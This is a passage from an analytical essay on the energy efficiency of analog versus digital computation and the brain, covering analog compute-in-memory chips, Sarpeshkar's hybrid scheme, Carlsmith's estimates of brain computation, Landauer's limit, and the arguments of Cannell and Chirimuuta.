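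The digital chip is the most precise of the three and uses a fifteenth of the energy of the flash chip per operation. But that figure excludes the energy for reloading weights. The digital chip holds less than a hundredth as many weights as the flash chip, so it would have to reload them constantly to run a large network. The flash prototype also has extra circuits for testing, which a later version could drop. Even so, these measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that analog arithmetic at 3 or 4 bits necessarily beats digital.

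### The cost of conversion

The converters use up much of the energy that analog computation saves. Narayanan and colleagues report only total power, but *SMART-AIMC* (2026) and *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) both find that ADCs account for most of the energy used in analog arrays. In the design that *SMART-AIMC* studies, analog summation is about ten times as efficient as digital summation, but it also shrinks the signal, which makes conversion harder. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) identifies conversion as the bottleneck for accuracy too, because the sums fill only part of the ADC's range.

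The share of energy spent on analog-to-digital conversion depends on how many products are summed before each conversion. Murmann's model divides the energy of the analog-to-digital converter (ADC) by the number of rows in the array. With 1,152 rows and 4-bit numbers, his equations give about 3.8 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, of which conversion takes a little over a quarter. With 64 rows, the share rises to about 80 percent. At 8 bits, it is around 85 percent even with 1,152 rows, because the sum of so many products needs an ADC about 5 bits more precise than the inputs.

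Converting less often also helps. Kunal and colleagues calculated that the converters' share is 13.2 percent when several layers run between conversions, compared with 52.2 percent in an earlier design that converts after each layer. Sarpeshkar's advice to space out the restorers therefore addresses the main weakness of these chips today, although most are not designed this way.

A complete system loses more efficiency. Murmann describes a 64-by-64 array whose efficiency drops by a factor of about 4.5 when fetching data from outside is included. Some networks also have shapes that leave part of an array idle, and digital chips can skip multiplications by zero more easily. He thought that even a five- to tenfold advantage in a realistic setting would require getting every part of the system right.

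The 2026 measurements do not show that advantage. The flash chip performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule, slightly below the rated peak of a B200, which benefits from a newer manufacturing process. The flash figure also covers only the multiplications and sums, because the team ran the rest of the network in software. The better argument for the chip is probably its storage density. It fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimeter, which could save much of the energy a large model uses to move weights.

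### The brain as a hybrid computer

In 1998, Sarpeshkar thought it "likely" that the brain uses hybrid computation, and he called this an important and underappreciated reason for its efficiency. Synaptic currents add up on a neuron's membrane much as currents add up on a wire. Dendrites, the branches that receive these currents, combine them in graded ways. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets, like a capacitor in the counting circuit. The brain also spreads the work over an enormous number of noisy connections.

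Estimates of neural precision fall in the range where analog computation does well. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses that connected the same two cells in a rat's hippocampus. The two synapses in a pair were nearly the same size. From the small differences, the team estimated that synapses come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits of precision. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has estimated a precision of 6 to 7 bits for the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

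The figure of 4.7 bits describes how precisely a synapse can store its strength, but the signals it sends are much noisier. If half of all arriving spikes release no transmitter, a single arrival has an SNR of about 1. Telling 26 strengths apart takes an SNR of about 676, so a downstream cell would have to average about 676 spikes from one synapse, which takes more than 11 minutes at one spike per second. Neurons can average over many synapses instead. This fits the picture of many low-energy, noisy wires, though each wire's signal is less precise than 4.7 bits.

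The analogy is weakest for signal restoration. A spike regains its full height as it travels, so it does not weaken with distance. But a neuron does not round its input to one of *M* levels before passing it on. Its spike timing varies continuously and carries noise into the next cell, and the fibers that conduct spikes can also carry graded voltages.

Restoration might happen in groups of neurons instead. Hahnloser, Sarpeshkar and colleagues (2000) proposed in *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit* that the cortex selects a discrete set of active neurons, which respond in a graded way. Their circuit shows that discrete selection and graded responses can coexist, but it doesn't show that the cortex works this way.

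Some theoretical work supports the idea of an optimal SNR in neurons. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) modeled a population of ion channels, the pores that let charge through the membrane. Having more channels makes the signal more reliable but uses more energy, and in the model a certain number of channels gives the most information per unit of energy. That number depends on the inputs, so the same precision would not be best everywhere in the brain.

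### Rival explanations for the brain's efficiency

None of this evidence shows how much energy the hybrid scheme saves. Cressman and Sarpeshkar now state as fact that neurons compute this way, and point out that people learn language from about a hundredth as many examples as an AI system needs. But a better learning method could produce that difference on any hardware.

Sparse firing is one rival explanation. In slides on brain-inspired chips, Boahen (2019) described the energy of an operation as proportional to the number of active neurons times the number of connections each one has. At the low firing rate estimated from the brain's energy use, 0.16 spikes per second, a neuron fires in about one millisecond out of 6,250. A machine that updated every connection every millisecond would do thousands of times as much work as one that responded only to spikes. Digital machines can also work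 by responding only to spikes. Sparse firing can explain low total power but not low energy per spike through a synapse, because that measure already excludes silent neurons. The hybrid scheme could still contribute to a low energy per spike.

Memory placement directly affects the energy per event. Murmann puts the energy needed to read one byte from even a small memory at about 1,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 25 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiply-accumulate. Synapses don't need this fetch, and neither does the digital SRAM chip while its weights stay in place. That chip performs about 14 times as many operations per joule as a B200 at its rated peak. The comparison favors the SRAM chip, since a B200's power also runs everything else on the accelerator. Still, it suggests that a machine can gain much of the brain's kind of efficiency without analog arithmetic,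 by keeping memory next to computation.

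## How Carlsmith's report and later efficiency arguments use the tradeoff

### How much computation is enough

Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain, and that 10^21 very likely would be. He is estimating a sufficient budget, and the smallest sufficient one could be much lower. He compares the brain to an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks. The bridge shows that 100,000 bricks can span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

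Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the brain. The mechanistic method counts the FLOPs needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other. The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy needed to erase information. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move data.

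| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, low | 1 FLOP per spike through synapse | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Mechanistic, high | About 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Edge and motion detection, scaled up to the brain | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier, scaled up to the brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
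| Communication | Data movement, compared with Nvidia's V100 chip | Up to 10^14 |

Carlsmith takes the mechanistic estimates most seriously, and these use figures from Sarpeshkar's 2010 book. Sarpeshkar's 1998 paper on analog and digital computation matters only for the limit method.

### Sarpeshkar's FLOPs per synapse

In the simplest mechanistic model, each spike that reaches a synapse takes one FLOP to simulate. The computer adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, and it doesn't have to multiply because a spike is either present or absent.

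Sarpeshkar counted more operations per spike. After a spike arrives, channels at the synapse open and close gradually, so the effect on the neuron rises and decays over about 20 milliseconds. Engineers call this a filter, and Sarpeshkar assumed that a computer needs 40 FLOPs to reproduce it. Carlsmith was not sure how he got that number, though two operations per millisecond would give it. Sarpeshkar added at least one FLOP for multiplication and at least 10 for learning, for a total of at least 50 per spike. In the book, he assumed 240 trillion synapses, each receiving five spikes per second. That makes 1.2 × 10^15 events per second and 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he presented as a lower bound.

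The estimate is a bound only if the assumed firing rate is right. At 0.16 spikes per second, the rate estimated from the brain's energy use, the same 50 FLOPs give about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith set his high-end estimate at 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, partly to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 and partly to allow for anything he had missed. Two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarize the gradual opening and closing of ion channels with little computation, or leave it out.

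None of this depends on the analog–digital tradeoff, because the 40 and the 10 are counts of digital arithmetic operations and don't take noise or power into account. They would be the same if synapses used a thousand times more energy. At most they illustrate the idea behind the tradeoff, since the physics of a synapse's channels produces its filter, while a digital computer has to calculate it.

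Jake Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, objects that the 100-FLOP figure is poorly justified because it rests mostly on one outlying expert's view and is otherwise padding. He is largely right about synaptic transmission, but Carlsmith had other reasons to go that high for learning, including a rough estimate for a more complex model of memory and several experts sympathetic to a range of 1 to 100 FLOPs. Cannell grants that the objection changes little, because Carlsmith's central estimate is 10^15 either way. Cutting the high end to 10 FLOPs would lower the top of the mechanistic range from 10^17 to 10^16.

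### The limit from erasing bits

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A machine that resets a bit to 0 ends up in the same state whether the bit was 0 or 1, so it has fewer possible states and therefore lower entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the machine loses. The minimum heat released is kT ln 2 per bit, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature.

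On 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. To turn this into FLOP/s, Carlsmith needed to know how many bits an operation erases:

- An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. Unless the machine saves an input, it loses at least 8 bits, which allows about 10^21 operations per second.
- Digital multipliers also erase intermediate results. A 2011 study by Hänninen and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, put the most efficient existing design at 8*n*² erasures for *n*-bit numbers, or 512 for 8 bits. This allows about 10^19 multiplications per second.
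- Real chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches. With Sarpeshkar's 3,000 transistors per 8-bit multiplication, and every transistor switching once, the maximum would be about 2 × 10^18.

Carlsmith notes that analog multiplication may be far more efficient than digital multiplication, citing Sarpeshkar's 1998 count of four to eight transistors for an analog multiplier. He therefore gives the 10^19 figure little weight.

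Suppose, in the bridge example, that every brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough to copy the bridge if it is made of brick. But if it is made of steel, the mortar is a poor guide to how many bricks a copy would need, because one steel beam may replace many bricks and need hardly any mortar. Likewise, the brain's 20 watts limits how many digital multiplications it could perform. But if the brain does the same work with fewer erasures, a digital computer could need more than 10^19 FLOP/s to match it.

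Analog computation is only one way this could happen. A computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backward, and the extra time and memory seem manageable. So even the highest figure in the table, 7 × 10^21, also assumes that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation.

### Is analog multiplication really cheaper at the limit?

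Sarpeshkar compared working circuits, but comparing ideal analog and digital circuits, the kind Landauer's limit applies to, gives a different result. The thermal minimum energy for an analog signal is 8kT × SNR, and 8 bits of precision require an SNR of 65,536. The table compares this minimum with Landauer's limit, the earlier estimate for a real digital circuit, and the brain's total power divided by 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

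| Operation | Energy in units of kT | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| 512 erasures at Landauer's limit | 355 | 1.5 × 10^-18 |
| 8-bit analog signal at the thermal minimum | 520,000 | 2.2 × 10^-15 |
| 8-bit digital multiply-accumulate, 28-nanometer chip | 4.4 million | 1.9 × 10^-14 |
| One spike through synapse, at 20 W | 47 million | 2 × 10^-13 |

An ideal analog multiplier needs about 1,500 times as much energy as an ideal digital one. The gap narrows at lower precision, but the digital limit is still lower by a factor of 23 at 4 bits and remains lower even at 1 bit. Analog circuits can use less energy in practice because real digital circuits use far more energy than Landauer's limit, in this case more than 10,000 times as much. The 1998 comparison therefore doesn't show that the brain could exceed 10^19 multiplications per second by being analog.

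Other assumptions could still change the result. Products added on one wire share that wire's thermal minimum energy, so adding about 1,500 of them would lower the analog energy per product to the digital limit. A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, but if each receives one spike per second, only 20 to 200 of them receive a spike in any 20 milliseconds, far fewer than the 1,500 needed.

The precision of the analog event matters more, because a computer might use 8-bit arithmetic to imitate something much rougher. An analog event with less than about 2.7 bits of precision could use less energy than 512 erasures, and a single synaptic event, with an SNR of about 1, is well below that precision. The amount of arithmetic that one event replaces also matters. If a synapse's physics replaces Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOPs, and each FLOP counts as an 8-bit multiplication, the break-even point rises to about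 5.6 bits, above the 4.7 bits estimated from synapse sizes. On those assumptions, Carlsmith's caution is justified, though not by the transistor counts he cites.

The brain is far from any of these limits. About 10^14 spikes pass through its synapses per second, so each spike through a synapse would have to be worth about 100,000 multiplications for the total to exceed 10^19 per second. Carlsmith found this kind of evidence more persuasive than Landauer's principle. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT. One molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to match the usefulness of one FLOP, which would mean the brain does the equivalent of less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

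This is strong evidence, but it depends on what biologists know about the brain's mechanisms. A very efficient process that nobody has noticed could be an exception, and no law of physics rules that out.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell uses the tradeoff much more directly. He argues that the brain is already close to the practical energy limit for irreversible computing, meaning any computing that erases bits as it goes, as all ordinary computers do. His argument runs as follows:

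1. The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, and each handles a spike about once every two seconds. Each event does the work of between one and ten low-precision multiply-accumulates, so the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 of them per second.
2. An analog signal consists of many separate charges, and more charges mean less relative noise. A precision of *b* bits takes about 2^(2*b*) charges, which agrees with the relation in Sarpeshkar's 1998 paper. Eight bits take 65,536, or roughly 100,000.
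3. At the brain's low voltages, moving that many charges takes about 10^-15 joules. All the synapses together then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. An 8-bit digital multiplier needs about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 short pieces of wire, so it has no advantage at that precision. Digital wins only above about 8 bits.
5. The brain also has to send signals along about a million kilometers of axons and dendrites, which takes roughly another watt.

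The total is one or two watts, and Cannell assumes the brain uses about 10. By this account, a conventional computer of the same size would need at least about a tenth of the brain's power to do the same work.

He cares about the brain's efficiency because it affects how far and how suddenly AI could improve. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving long after AI had matched it, and progress could be sudden. If the brain is near the limit, AI would reach the brain's efficiency only when hardware had little room left to improve.

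The weakest step is assuming 8 bits of precision. At 4.7 bits, a signal needs about 680 charges, and the minimum power for all the synapses falls to about a hundredth of a watt. Cannell answers that synapses vary in precision, that the most precise ones use most of the energy, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits to learn well. He also notes that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event, as his model predicts. But a synapse could use that many ions even if it needed only a hundredth as many.

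Without the synapses, the argument depends on the wiring, and no law of physics sets the minimum energy for wiring. Cannell's figure of 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometer fits the wires on chips well. But one critic pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data over 100 meters of copper for 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit and distance than Cannell's figure. Cables that thick are impractical inside a skull, so the brain may still be near the limit for wires of its own size.

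Critics also dispute Cannell's assumption that each digital switch must dissipate about 1 electronvolt, some 40 kT, to be reliable. One replied that a high energy barrier protects a bit, but the machine needn't lose all of the barrier's energy as heat, so reliable erasure can dissipate close to kT ln 2. That is correct for slow erasure, but fast switches dissipate more. If the practical minimum were 50 times lower than Cannell assumes, the crossover would fall from 8 bits to a little over 4.

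### Whether the brain uses its synapses well

The more basic objection is that a synaptic event can't replace an arbitrary multiplication, so the number of events per second doesn't measure performance the way a chip's FLOP/s rating does. One critic gave the example of a gas, which might take 10^15 FLOP/s to simulate even though its particles aren't doing that much useful work. Engineers can also remove many connections from an artificial network without changing much of what it does, and the same may be true of the brain.

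Cannell answers that these are questions about software. Graphics chips spend much of their time multiplying by zero, and people still rate them by their peak speed. He adds that the brain rewires itself as it learns, so it combines the flexibility of a programmable chip with the efficiency of a custom one. Deep learning runs on roughly the operations he attributes to synapses, and he takes its success as evidence that those operations are useful.

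The comparison with peak ratings is fair for hardware, but it narrows what he can conclude. Showing that synapses use little energy for low-precision operations doesn't establish a limit on how much thinking a machine could do with 10 watts. For that, he also has to show that the brain's algorithms are close to the best possible. He argues this separately, mainly from vision, where artificial networks learn features much like those in the visual cortex. This part of his case is less convincing than the energy estimates, because two systems can converge on the same method without it being the most efficient one.

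### The price of ignoring the material

Philosophers call a computation medium independent if it doesn't matter what the machine is made of. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that this independence leaves some of a medium's capacity unused. Her example is signaling with a forearm. A digital code uses two positions, so the arm conveys one bit. Using the whole range of angles can convey much more, but the signals may be misread. The code also then depends on how arms move, so it is hard to transfer to, say, a candle.

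Chirimuuta cites Sarpeshkar's 1998 paper for the point that a digital machine ignores nearly all the physical properties of its parts. It also uses resources to keep those properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages. She argues that brains did not have the resources for this as they evolved, and would have used whatever properties of living cells could carry information, including their chemistry. A formal description of everything the brain can do would then be too detailed to run on anything else with a feasible amount of resources. She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means that the system approximates the brain's own algorithms and has consciousness and understanding. She allows that artificial networks may have an alien kind of intelligence.

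Chirimuuta's argument requires only that the brain use much less energy than a medium-independent design, not that it be optimal, so it avoids much of the dispute over Cannell's numbers. But Sarpeshkar's result is narrower than she needs, because it favors analog computation only at low precision. A design that ignores the material therefore sometimes uses less energy. His hybrid scheme also depends on restoring signals to fixed levels, which deliberately discards physical detail. And Chirimuuta herself says that most analog computers can also be rebuilt from different materials.

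The case for infeasibility therefore depends on how much of the brain's chemistry a computer would have to simulate. Chirimuuta gives no figure and calls for someone to estimate it. Carlsmith had already considered the question and expected chemical signals beyond ordinary synaptic transmission to add little to the computation required, because they tend to be slow and infrequent and to act on whole groups of cells. By one estimate he cites, a neuron fires several hundred spikes for each packet of neuropeptides (larger signaling molecules) it releases. His view could be wrong, since much of this chemistry is poorly understood, but it is more specific than the argument from evolutionary efficiency.

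### Energy per operation and capability

Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between a brain, which uses about 17 watts, and a large computing cluster, which uses about 2 megawatts, or nearly 120,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out how much computation the cluster does. At the efficiency assumed earlier for a current accelerator under realistic conditions, 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, the cluster would perform 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. That is 2,400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 24 times the top of his mechanistic range.

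A machine can therefore be less efficient than the brain and still do more. Critics of Cannell compare the brain to a bird and the machine to an airplane. A bird may fly farther on a given amount of energy, but an airplane burns far more fuel and arrives sooner.

Cannell replies that extra power doesn't overcome every limit. He estimates that a 2021 graphics chip could perform enough operations to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at roughly the brain's speed. Adding more chips would allow more copies but wouldn't make any one of them much faster.

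Even so, he estimates that each copy would use only about 1 kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $880 a year, much less than a salary. He and his critics agree that a machine could be practical if it were a hundred or a thousand times less efficient than the brain, but not if it were a billion times less efficient.
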